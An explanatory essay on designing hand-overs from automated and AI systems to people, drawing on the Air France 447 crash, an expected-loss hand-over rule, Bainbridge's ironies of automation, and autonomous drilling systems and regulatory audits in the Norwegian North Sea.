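# When an AI system should hand a decision to a human

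## Uncertainty, consequences and the ways a person can step in

In a hand-over, an AI system passes a decision, or control, to a person. AI systems now act or advise on drilling rigs, in power-grid control rooms, in clinics, in cars and in software development, and each needs some rule for when a person takes the decision. The rule has a trigger, the condition that starts the hand-over, and gives the person certain powers, from correcting one setting to taking over completely. Designers usually base the trigger on two criteria: the system's assessment is uncertain, and a mistake would seriously harm people or the environment. Both criteria predate AI. Automation in airliners and chemical plants has been passing control back to people for decades, and one of the best-documented hand-over failures involved an ordinary autopilot.

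### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 216 passengers and 12 crew, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. The BEA, France's air-accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which had lain on the Atlantic floor for 23 months. It published its final report in July 2012.

At about 2:00 the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ten minutes later, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, the outside probes from which an aircraft measures its airspeed. The onboard computers detected that the airspeed readings no longer agreed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control, and the aircraft lost the protections that normally keep a pilot from stalling it. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The cure is to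 lower the nose.)

The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up, while swinging the stick from side to side to level the wings. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft was falling at nearly 11,000 feet a minute when the recordings ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the hand-over, and all 228 people on board died.

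The trigger for the handover seems reasonable, because an autopilot working from false airspeeds can issue dangerous commands. The BEA thought this was probably why the emergency procedure calls for switching it off. The pilots' task also didn't look difficult in principle. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and in the control mode that remained, an A330 stays nearly level if the pilot leaves the pitch alone.

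The problem was that the crew received incomplete and misleading information along with the controls. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message on the cockpit display said so. The crew saw the consequences (autopilot off, thrust control off, protections lost) without the cause. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times, and at the onset of the stall it indicated nose up. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning returned. At least twice the pilot reacted by pulling up again, and the warning stopped. Each of the three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed once in an A330 simulator, in a scenario set shortly after take-off with no alarms. The co-pilots had never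 practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to apply the procedure and tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, but their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had concluded from this that the procedure was keeping the risk under control. The BEA judged that the whole safety model depended on the assumption that a crew can always steady the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault quickly.

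The courts have disagreed about who is responsible for that assumption. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but the Paris appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge faulted the lower court for overlooking the chain of causes within which the pilots had acted. The accusations concerned the quality of the hand-over. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) lists them as Air France's failure to train crews for iced probes and Airbus's failure to do enough to warn airlines or ensure that crews received that training. Both companies said they would appeal.

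### Uncertainty

To trigger the handover, the autopilot's computers only had to compare several measurements of the same quantity, not estimate a probability. An AI model that reads a scan or forecasts a fault usually has no second instrument to compare with, so designers use the model's own uncertainty, which comes in two kinds.

More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, but it would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the situation. For example, if a model that looks for bleeding in head scans was trained only on adults, a child's scan raises epistemic uncertainty. If the image is blurred because the patient moved, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training scans will not sharpen the image. A common way to tell the two apart is to train several models on the same task and see whether they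 agree. If ten models all give a 50% chance of bleeding, that points to noise in the image. If five give 95% and five give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement points to a gap in what they have learned.

Handing a case to a person is more likely to help when the model lacks knowledge than when the data are unclear. A children's radiologist may well know what a model trained on adult scans does not. But if the scan is blurred, she sees the same blur, so passing her the case gains little unless she can do something the model cannot, such as order a second scan.

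A trigger based on confidence also needs calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. Of 1,000 answers that a calibrated model gives at 95% confidence, about 50 are wrong. If 150 are wrong, the model is overconfident, and any threshold set on its confidence lets through three times the errors its designers planned for. Calibration alone is not enough. A model that reports 90% confidence in every case and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which cases a person should see.

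Calibration also holds only for the kind of data it was measured on. A model can be confidently wrong about an input unlike its training data, so some systems separately check how far each input is from that data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with bodies, cautions that calibration and these checks reveal only some of what a model doesn't know, and that they help only if the rest of the system represents the uncertainty and acts on it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists intervention triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of robot safety. Confidence is probably the most convenient trigger to build, but on present evidence a designer should not make it the only one.

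### Consequences

The second criterion includes the severity of an error, meaning how many people it could hurt and how badly, how much it would destroy, and how far a spill would spread. It also includes reversibility, which determines when a person has to be involved. A person can review a decision afterwards and correct it if the error can be undone, but otherwise has to step in beforehand. Kim and colleagues therefore count states from which a robot cannot recover its task as safety failures, alongside harm to people, objects and the environment.

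An action can also be reversible for only a limited time. In a long task, an early misreading may have no visible effect until the robot touches something several steps later, when the mistake is no longer easy to correct. A designer who classes an action as reversible is therefore also assuming that somebody will notice a mistake in time.

Harm to people and harm to the environment are hard to compare on one scale. An injury usually has an identifiable victim and comes to light quickly. A slow leak may spread for weeks without appearing on any operator's screen, and the people it eventually harms may live far from the plant. Putting a single figure on both means deciding how much polluted water is equivalent to one injury, which is a moral judgement that sensor data cannot settle. The alternative is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, so that reducing one cannot justify exceeding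 the limit on the other. Sometimes preventing one kind of harm causes the other, as when venting gas from an overpressured vessel protects the workers beside it but pollutes the air.

Stopping is not always the cautious choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot that is balancing or holding up a load can do damage by halting, so its designers have to work out the lowest-risk move for each task.

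### A rule that combines them

The two criteria fit into one comparison of expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that the AI system errs on a case and *q* the chance that the person does. Let *L* be the loss from an error and *c* the cost of handing over, including the person's time and any harm from delay. Leaving the decision with the system costs *pL* on average. Handing it over costs *qL* + *c*. So the system should hand over when

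*pL* > *qL* + *c*, which is the same as *p* − *q* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose the person errs once in a hundred such cases, so *q* = 0.01, and a hand-over adds a loss of *c* = 500, in the same unit as *L*. With *L* = 5,000 at stake, *c*/*L* is 0.1 and the system should hand over once its own chance of error passes 0.11. With 1,000,000 at stake, *c*/*L* is 0.0005 and the threshold drops to 0.0105. A calibrated system should therefore hand over when its confidence is below 89% in the smaller case and below 98.95% in the larger.

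Raising the stakes lowers the threshold towards *q* but never below it, so high stakes alone never justify a hand-over to someone more likely to err. If the system errs in 0.5% of cases and the person in 1%, then with 1,000,000 at stake the system's expected loss is 5,000 and the person's is 10,500, including the cost of the hand-over. The gap grows with *L*. People often feel that grave decisions belong with a human regardless, and there may be good reasons for that, such as wanting somebody to be accountable, but handing over reduces errors only if *q* is lower than *p*. When the stakes are so low that an error costs less than the hand-over, the system should keep the case even if it is sure to be wrong.

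At the higher stakes, applying the rule requires distinguishing an error rate of 1.05% from one of 1%, which would take well over 100,000 recorded cases to do with any confidence. Few operators of dangerous equipment have that many. In practice, then, the decision at very high stakes depends on whether the system or the person is more accurate on that sort of case, and often only a rough answer is available.

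A single error rate also doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. An earlier analysis, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, treats them separately. Its criterion for choosing between a human and automation uses the rates of both errors for each, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and how often failures occur. Suppose failures occur in one case in 1,000, a miss causes a loss of 1,000,000, and a false alarm causes a loss of 1,000. Automation that misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without a failure loses an average of about 60 per case. A person who misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 1% also loses about 60. If failures become twice as frequent, the automation's average loss rises to about 70 and the person's to about 110, even though their error rates haven't changed.

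The condition also assumes that *c* stays fixed as *L* grows. In an emergency, delay puts people in danger, so part of *c* grows with *L*. If *c* is a fixed part *c*₀ plus a share *k* of the loss, the condition becomes *p* − *q* > *c*₀/*L* + *k*. However large *L* gets, the system's chance of error must exceed the person's by more than *k* to justify a handover. If the delay adds 5% of the full loss, the threshold in the million-unit example rises from 0.0105 to 0.0605. Flight 447 shows why *k* can be large. The BEA found that the pilots needed to make a firmer correction with every second that passed.

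The person's error rate also varies. A system hands over the cases it found difficult, and many of those are difficult for people as well, so an average taken over routine work will understate the person's error rate on them. Some medical-imaging systems learn from data when to defer, in effect comparing the two error rates case by case. A sudden hand-over raises *q* further. The designers of the A330 had grounds for thinking that a trained crew would do better than an autopilot without airspeeds, and one crash cannot prove them wrong, given that earlier crews came through safely. But the crash does show that *q* depended heavily on things the companies could have changed, including whether a message named the fault and whether crews had practised at altitude.

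### What the person can do

Most designs give a person more options than deciding everything or nothing. In a partial intervention, the person changes, limits, approves or rejects what the system does while it keeps running. In a direct intervention, the person takes control or stops the system. The table lists interventions from mildest to strongest.

| Intervention | Kind | Time it demands | Knowledge it demands |
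|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Partial | Little, provided the system can safely wait | The one fact or preference in question |
| Change a target or limit | Partial | Seconds to enter, often longer to see the effect | How the process responds to the setting, and its safe range |
| Approve or veto an action | Partial | Enough to examine the action before it takes effect | What the action will do and how it could be wrong |
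| Order a safe state | Partial | One command | That something is wrong, and that the safe state is safe at this moment |
| Take manual control | Direct | Immediate action, while still working out what is happening | The current state, where it is heading, and a practised skill |
| Shut down | Direct | One action if stopping is simple, a long sequence if it is not | What stopping does to people and equipment, and how to restart |

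A safe state is a condition the system can reach and hold without help while a person works out what to do. Ordering the system into one counts as a partial intervention because the system makes the move itself and keeps running. This is often the best trade-off in the table, since the person only needs to know that something is wrong, and the pause gives them time to find out what.

A stronger intervention does not always demand more of the person, and shutting a system down can be easier than approving a complicated plan. Taking manual control is the most demanding, because it requires situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next) when the person has had the least chance to form it. Researchers have measured in seconds how long drivers need to take over from automated cars, and an airliner near its maximum altitude may not have many seconds to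 spare. On flight 447, the hand-over went straight to manual control, without warning and while the captain was out of the cockpit. No milder option existed at that point, and an aircraft in flight cannot pull over as a car can.

Requiring a person's approval can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A person who approves whatever appears on the screen delays the decision without checking it. The BEA thought it likely that the pilot of flight 447 followed the flight director's bars while the stall warning was sounding.

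For any kind of intervention, the person must be able to see that it is needed and have the means to carry it out (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it, and that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. Under the rule, a person without information or authority has a high *q*, whatever their job title. The paper also counts slower forms of intervention, such as a developer noticing over several weeks that a model is drifting and retraining it. Retraining comes too late for the current case, but it lowers *p* for later ones.

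### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of this problem a quarter of a century before flight 447. She was writing mainly about process plants, where a computer ran normal operation and an operator was supposed to take over when something abnormal happened. Her starting point was that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks nobody could work out how to automate.

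The operator then loses the practice that those tasks require. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. Since physical skills fade when unused, a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may have only a beginner's skill when he takes over. The BEA found that the pilot's large stick movements on flight 447 kept the aircraft rolling when he was trying to level it. The operator also takes over when something has probably already gone wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter load than usual, and he is likely to have neither.

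Knowledge also fades without use, because people retrieve best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Understanding the current state of a process also takes time, which someone called in by an alarm doesn't have. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

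Having the operator watch closely in the meantime does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She added that if the computer was installed because it decides better than the operator, checking its decisions is an impossible task for the operator.

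Her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures that unfold at speeds between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies too.

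*Ironies of Automation* argues from scattered studies and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. Later work has mostly supported the direction of its argument. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) calls the same pattern the "automation conundrum", in which people pay less attention to automation and are less ready to step in as it becomes more reliable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that engineers too often treat the variability of human performance as a fault to suppress, when training, procedures and automation would hardly work without it. Bainbridge would have partly agreed, since she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when nobody was rushing them. She worried about time pressure and lack of practice, and both get worse as hand-overs become rarer. An operator who deals with alarms all day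 gets practice on the job. The most successful automated systems seldom need anyone to step in, so they may need the most spending on training.

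## Automated drilling in the North Sea

On a drilling rig, the person who would take over from an automated system is already at the controls. The driller sits in a cabin on the rig and operates a winch that raises and lowers the pipe, a motor that turns it, and pumps that push drilling mud down through it. On many Norwegian rigs, software now gives some of the commands to this equipment while the driller watches. If the software fails, the driller can reach every control immediately but may not know what state the well is in, because almost everything that matters happens far below the rig, where there are few instruments.

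### A hole that is hard to observe

The mud flows down inside the pipe, out through the drill bit and back up through the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the rock, carrying the cuttings with it. The mud's pressure also keeps the well under control. If the pressure falls below that of the oil, gas or water in the surrounding rock, those fluids flow into the well. If the pressure rises too far, the rock fractures and mud escapes into the cracks. Even at the right pressure, cuttings can pile up and block the annulus (a pack-off), the wall of the hole can collapse, and the pipe can get stuck.

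A stuck pipe mostly causes delay and expense, but an inflow can bring gas up to a rig full of people and spill oil into the sea. Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident* describes a loss of well control on the rig Deepsea Bollsta, whose crew had just cut through a steel casing 160 metres below the seabed. Large volumes of water and about 930 kg of gas gushed onto the rig. One of the 114 people on board suffered minor injuries. The crew was permanently plugging the well, not drilling it, so the incident isn't evidence about automated drilling, but it shows how quickly a problem in a well can reach the people on the rig.

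A crew that drills too fast produces more cuttings than the mud can carry away. Drilling too slowly is also risky, because it leaves bare rock unprotected for longer and the hole may become unstable.

*Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues, 2021) calls the drilling process "poorly observed". Most live measurements come from the top of the well: the weight hanging from the hook, the torque needed to turn the pipe, and the pressure at the pumps. On most rigs, readings from near the bit travel up as pressure pulses in the mud, which carry very little data. The driller and any software must therefore infer the state of the hole from indirect signs, and one sign can have several causes. If the pipe becomes harder to pull, for instance, it may be dragging through a bed of cuttings, or a thick cake left by the mud on a porous layer of rock may be holding it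 against the wall.

Engineers handle this with correction factors. They calculate what the pump pressure should be in a clean hole of the planned width and compare it with the measured pressure. If the correction needed for the annulus is 1, the model fits. A higher value may mean an obstruction, and a lower one may mean that the hole has washed out and become wider than the bit.

### How NORCE's system chooses

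In a 2021 paper, Cayeux and colleagues at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, describe software that drills a section of a well by itself. They considered two approaches to autonomy, one in which the system never needs help, as a distant space mission might require, and one in which it relies on a person when automatic recovery fails. They chose the second because a rig always has a driller.

The system picks the series of actions that it expects to finish the section soonest, counting the time that incidents are likely to cost:

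*T* = Σ *t*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*e*) × *m*(*e*)

Here *t*(*a*) is the time action *a* takes, *P*(*e*) is the probability of incident *e*, and *m*(*e*) is the time needed to fix it. Take a plan that needs 10 hours and has a 20% risk of an incident that takes 48 hours to fix. Its expected duration is 10 + 0.2 × 48 = 19.6 hours. A gentler plan that needs 13 hours and has a 5% risk of the same incident has an expected duration of 13 + 0.05 × 48 = 15.4 hours, so the system chooses it. The system would choose the faster plan only if that plan's risk fell below 11.25%.

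To apply this continuously, the NORCE team used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The designers list the states the well could be in and estimate how likely each action is to move it from one state to another, and at what cost. A computer then works out the best action for each state. Here, a state consists of the hole's depth, the real friction against sliding, turning and mud flow, and the system's current estimate of each friction value.

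The system has three main options. It can drill, if necessary at a reduced pace. It can reciprocate, which means moving the turning pipe up and down with the pumps running to clear out cuttings. Or it can run a friction test, raising and lowering the pipe without turning it to measure how much it drags. Reciprocation and friction tests both take time away from drilling, and the test also makes the pipe more likely to stick, because the pipe moves without turning. Both take less extra time just before the rig adds a new length of pipe, since it has to lift the bit then anyway.

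A friction measurement becomes less reliable with time, because cuttings keep moving after the test. The system fits a line through recent measurements and extends it to the present, with a margin of error. A wide margin makes a new test more worthwhile. Suppose the last test is old, the system estimates an 8% risk of a 48-hour incident, and a half-hour test would let it continue drilling at a 5% risk. The test would save 0.03 × 48 = 1.44 hours on average and take 0.5 hours, so it is worth running. If the last test is recent and a new one would only lower the risk from 4% to 3.5%, it would save 0.24 hours on average and is not worth running.

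In this design, uncertainty makes the system slow down or take a measurement, but does not by itself trigger a hand-over. That seems right for a well, because the driller has the same few surface readings as the software and may be no better at estimating the friction a kilometre down. A friction test reduces the epistemic uncertainty for both.

The friction estimates also set the alarm limits. If the system overestimates friction, the limits are too high and a real blockage can grow unnoticed. If it underestimates friction, the limits are too low and false alarms interrupt drilling. The cost function penalises both outcomes, so the best policy keeps the hole clean and the friction estimates accurate.

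A more serious limitation is that the system minimises lost time, not harm. It treats a stuck pipe and an inflow of gas as equally bad if each takes 48 hours to fix. Rare disasters barely affect the expected duration. If a blowout had one chance in 100,000 and would cause a delay of 5,000 hours, it would add 0.05 hours, or three minutes, and doubling its chance would add only three more.

In addition to this sum, Cayeux and colleagues set hard limits on pressure and speed, described below, that apply however much time a riskier command would save. These resemble the separate limits for each kind of harm discussed in the previous section. The study also excluded well control, the handling of an actual inflow, so the system never managed the part of drilling with the gravest consequences for the crew and the sea. "Well control" does appear in the study's list of incidents with an estimated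 cost, but only as a possible delay for the planner to weigh.

### Tests in a simulator and on a rig

The NORCE team connected the software to an industrial drilling control system and a detailed simulator of a well. The test section was 300 metres long and 8½ inches wide and ended at a depth of 1,300 metres, tilted 60 degrees. Before the test, they ran the simulator for five days with randomly chosen actions, which produced ten drilled sections and about 100 examples of each type of action. They used these examples to estimate how much each action raises or lowers friction.

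In one example, the system planned to clean the hole from one starting state and to keep drilling from another with slightly different friction. In a second example, two states had the same average friction, but one estimate was less certain, and the system recommended a friction test for that state. When the simulated hole turned out to be in better condition than predicted, the system dropped the cleaning it had planned.

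These examples show that the software responds to risk and uncertainty as its designers intended. The study did not compare it with human drillers, so it does not establish whether the software drills faster or more safely than they do. None of the reported examples includes a hand-over, although the whole design depends on one. The well was also an easy test. Cuttings were not much of a problem, and a rise in friction in the annulus barely changed the pump pressure, so pressure incidents hardly affected the decisions. The system did not yet detect or respond to pipe vibrations, which the team left for later work.

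The work has since moved from simulation to a full-scale rig, where the NORCE team has drilled 500 metres autonomously, according to DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian drilling research programme. Simpler products, which NORCE sells through a company called Sekal, are in much wider use. DigiWells expected that by the end of 2025 every floating rig on the Norwegian shelf would have an automated system operated by the driller. An older warning system from the same research has run on more than 1,000 North Sea wells over about ten years. DigiWells reports that 9% of those wells needed a technical sidetrack (a new hole drilled around a problem), compared with a normal rate of 30%. Some of this difference may arise because companies that buy such a system are also more careful in other ways.

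### Protections that act before the driller

Three functions protect the driller from a bad command or a fault: safe operating envelopes, fault detection and recovery, and safe mode management. *Drilling Process Protection* defines all three in much the same way as NORCE. It comes from D-WIS, an industry project to let drilling software from different suppliers work with any rig.

A safe operating envelope is a set of limits on commands, which the software recalculates as conditions change. Raising the pipe quickly lowers the pressure below it, which can draw fluid out of the rock and into the hole. Lowering it quickly raises the pressure and can fracture the rock. The envelope therefore limits the pipe's speed in both directions, along with the flow of mud and the rate at which the pumps speed up and slow down. Mud left standing turns into a gel, which stops the cuttings from sinking. Breaking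 that gel too abruptly causes a surge of pressure, so the system imposes a minimum wait when the pumps restart. If anyone requests more than the maximum flow, the system runs the pumps at the maximum.

According to D-WIS, the envelope applies to human and automated commands alike, so it also limits the driller. Here the software changes a person's target or limit, whereas in the previous section's table of interventions a person changes the system's. This is useful when someone who has just taken over makes a hurried mistake, but it could be harmful if the software's model of the well is wrong and the driller has a reason to exceed the limit.

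Fault detection and recovery handles problems that develop even though every command was within limits. The software calculates the highest and lowest acceptable values for the hook load, torque and pump pressure, and responds when a reading goes outside them. The hook load, for example, has a margin of 2 tonnes. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* describes the responses.

| Abnormal reading | Immediate response | Attempted recovery |
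|---|---|---|
| Hook load too high or too low | Move the pipe the opposite way until the bit moves, then stop | Reciprocate to clean the hole |
| Torque too high | Stop turning, unwind the pipe and lift the bit off the bottom | Move the pipe up and down without turning it, restart rotation in steps, then reciprocate |
| Pump pressure too high | Cut the pump rate and lift the bit, then stop the pumps or find a flow the hole can take | Reciprocate to wear away the blockage |

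These automatic responses fit no row of the table of interventions, because nobody intervenes. They are the reliable kind that Bainbridge wanted for failures that unfold within seconds, and they also work while a person is in control. The pressure check has a known weakness. Readings from the bottom of the well arrive too slowly, so most rigs have to rely on pressure measured at the surface. The software may then react to a harmless obstruction inside the pipe as if the annulus were blocked.

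### Safe mode and the hand-over

The driller takes over when automatic recovery fails. For example, if the hook load is still erratic while the system reciprocates the pipe, the system stops trying to recover and enters safe mode. A hardware failure or a lost connection between the drilling software and the rig also triggers safe mode. One module tracks what the rig is doing, and another uses that context to choose a response, because a response that is safe while the bit is drilling may be wrong while the pipe is moving up.

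Safe mode management puts the machines into a state that should not immediately make things worse. Rodica Mihai, one of the NORCE researchers, told Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, that it is an alternative to shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. It corresponds to ordering a safe state in the table of interventions, except that the system triggers it automatically. The driller then takes manual control, which is the most demanding intervention in the table, but has some time to prepare, unlike the pilots of flight 447.

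D-WIS requires the state to last "at least a few tens of second". Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated cars in which people needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. A driller busy with something else might therefore have just enough time to turn back to the controls. Understanding the situation may take longer, because the driller can't see the hole the way a driver can see the road, and has to infer its condition from a handful of readings. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves at least a quarter of an hour for a comparable task.

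The figure is a minimum, and some safe states may last much longer, but conditions in a well keep changing after the machines stop. A car that has pulled off the road in a minimal risk manoeuvre can usually wait there. In a well, the mud thickens, the friction estimates go out of date and the bare rock remains unprotected. How long a state stays safe depends on the rock, the mud and what the rig was doing. A designer who promises the driller 30 seconds needs evidence that the driller can act in that time, and the simulated tests provide none.

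Software can detect all the triggers for safe mode, such as a lost connection or a failed recovery procedure. But if every sensor works, every reading is within limits and the software makes a bad decision, nothing starts a hand-over. The driller has to notice the problem and step in unprompted.

### When the driller has to notice

Mihai and her co-authors at NORCE have since written a paper on this, *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*. It describes three "what if" scenarios, which Havtil summarises. In one, an autonomous system makes decisions in real time from uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. In another, an AI system controls the pressure during managed pressure drilling, in which the top of the annulus is closed off and the pressure there is adjusted to stay within narrow limits. The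 operator supervises but loses situation awareness because the display does not show what the system bases its decisions on. In the third, a planning tool based on a language model produces a plan with errors before drilling starts, and its users do not understand the tool's limitations well enough to catch them.

The scenarios are thought experiments, so they are not evidence of how often such things happen, but they do show that the right moment to intervene differs from case to case. The driller in the real-time case may have seconds, while an engineer can check a plan for days before anyone drills. A mistake in a plan is easy to correct at that stage but dangerous if nobody catches it before a crew relies on it.

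The work's requirements concern what people can see. People operating the rig need to know what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while supervisors need to understand what it cannot do. Neither group should be shown too much information, since that can reduce situation awareness just as too little can. This is reasonable advice, but it includes no numerical threshold for intervening, such as a confidence level below which the driller must take over, so the driller has to judge when to intervene.

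Rigs increasingly combine systems from different suppliers, and Mihai also raises the possibility that these systems, which may use different data and models, will assess the same well differently. Software could detect such a disagreement and automatically alert the crew. Flight 447 showed that detection alone is not enough, so a drilling system would have to display the disagreement itself and not only its consequences.

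### How much a human barrier is worth

In 2024 Havtil commissioned a report from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) reviews research, standards and existing practice on AI in the petroleum industry, focusing on major accidents. Markussen and colleagues expect that in many cases the main obstacle to using AI safely will be people's limited ability to detect unsafe conditions.

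Norwegian offshore safety is based on the assumption that any system will eventually fail, so there must be independent barriers to stop a failure from becoming an accident. Some barriers work automatically, such as a safety system that shuts down a process when its own sensor shows too high a pressure. Others work only when a person activates them. An AI model may raise no alarm in a situation it was not trained for, and then these manual barriers are useless unless somebody realizes that something is wrong.

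Markussen and colleagues give several reasons why that is difficult. Operators tend to understand a system less well as it becomes more capable and complex. Small deviations from normal are hard to spot, which matters most when a process runs close to its limits. Faulty data can mislead both the software and the operator, so a second look at the same screen is not an independent check. People who nearly always accept a system's proposals can become trained "button pushers" who can no longer supervise it. According to the report, deep knowledge of the process is more useful in most cases than knowledge of how the AI works. This is a reason to keep experienced drillers on automated rigs, although, as Bainbridge warned, automation gives them less opportunity to maintain their skills.

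According to the report, safety standards recommend assuming that a barrier which a person has to activate reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. In the expected-loss rule, that means *q*, the person's chance of error, should be at least 0.1 for this kind of emergency. The worked example in the previous section used 0.01, which would be optimistic here. The factor of ten is a planning assumption, not a measurement, but it suggests how little safety engineers are prepared to rely on human intervention.

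Under the same standards, a company must assume that a control system not built to a formal safety standard will develop a dangerous, undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If a person is the only barrier, the company can therefore claim no better than one accident in a hundred years, or one every five years across twenty rigs. If the accident is a blowout, few people would accept that rate, so the company has to add a barrier that does not depend on anyone noticing the problem.

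NORCE's protections probably do not qualify as independent barriers. They run in the rig's control system, separately from the software that plans the drilling, but many of their limits come from models of the same well, calibrated with the same measurements. If the friction estimates are too high, the planner may be overconfident and the alarms too slow. Markussen and colleagues similarly argue that the override button is not an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI.

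They recommend that the industry look for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically and independently of the AI. They do not expect AI in the dedicated safety systems soon, because those must meet very strict standards. AI is likely to be used first in control systems, which face much weaker requirements because barriers are supposed to catch their failures. Barriers can do this only if the failure is detected in time, and more automation often makes independent detection harder.

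Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at the regulator Havtil, write that many experts and managers call their systems safe because there will always be a human in the loop. Various developers and leaders they talked to seemed unaware of the research on the human and organisational factors that affect how well that arrangement works. Companies involve future users in projects to some extent, but sometimes only late, and sometimes the users concentrate on normal operation rather than emergencies. Lootz and colleagues base this account on audits and meetings since 2018 and do not count how many companies it applies to. They also met developers who understood major accidents well and wanted to qualify their products properly.

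A principle of Norwegian risk management calls for caution when either uncertainty is high or the potential consequences are great, the same two criteria that most hand-over rules use. NORCE's formula instead multiplies probability by delay, so a low enough probability cancels out almost any consequence. Under the regulator's principle, a possible blowout calls for caution even if somebody has calculated that it is very unlikely, partly because the calculation may rest on weak assumptions about a new technology.

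### The orders to Vår Energi and Equinor

Havtil has applied this principle to companies that use automated drilling. From 10 to 12 December 2025, it audited how Vår Energi, a Norwegian oil company, assessed the risks of automated drilling systems, checked that they were fit for use, and introduced them on its rigs. Havtil (2026) found three non-conformities, its term for proven breaches of the regulations. They concerned the qualification of technology, the company's analyses, and its handling of non-conformities. Havtil issued an order on 5 February 2026.

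Qualification means showing, before a new technology goes into use, that it can meet the safety requirements under realistic conditions. Havtil's audit report says that Vår Energi had no process for this. The company had identified the need for one during 2025 but had not started work on it. It recognised that three of the systems needed qualification, but used its general procedure for managing changes instead. It could show the auditors broad goals, but no specific criteria covering the technology, the people and the organisation. It also could not explain how it would qualify the systems to work together, beyond the usual tests at installation.

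For two other systems, Novos and Drilltronics, Vår Energi considered qualification unnecessary because the industry had used them since 2017. It relied on the suppliers' assessments and on good experience elsewhere. The non-conformity on analyses concerned the same two systems. The company had made no assessment of its own when installing and using them, so it had not ensured that it chose solutions that would prevent dangerous operator errors. Long use elsewhere is evidence, but DNV's report explains why it is not enough: software can run for years without receiving the combination of inputs that exposes a fault, and a new rig has its own crew, displays and neighbouring systems.

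Vår Energi told the auditors that the crew would monitor the automation and step in if necessary. Havtil replied that on earlier audits it had found several situations in which automated drilling systems did not present information in a way that let the crew intervene effectively when the automation failed. This is probably the most direct evidence available on hand-overs in drilling, since it comes from inspections of equipment in use rather than simulations or scenarios. But the evidence is limited. The report does not specify how many rigs or which displays were involved, and the Vår Energi audit relied on documents, presentations and three interviews with managers. The auditors did not observe a driller taking over.

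Havtil judged the breaches serious. It ordered that, before taking the systems into use, Vår Energi draw up criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling technology and show through qualification that the technology can meet the requirements. The company had two weeks to present a binding plan with dates. The order does not prescribe a trigger or a minimum response time for the driller. Norwegian regulations mostly set goals and leave the means to the companies, so Vår Energi has to work out what its drillers need to take over safely.

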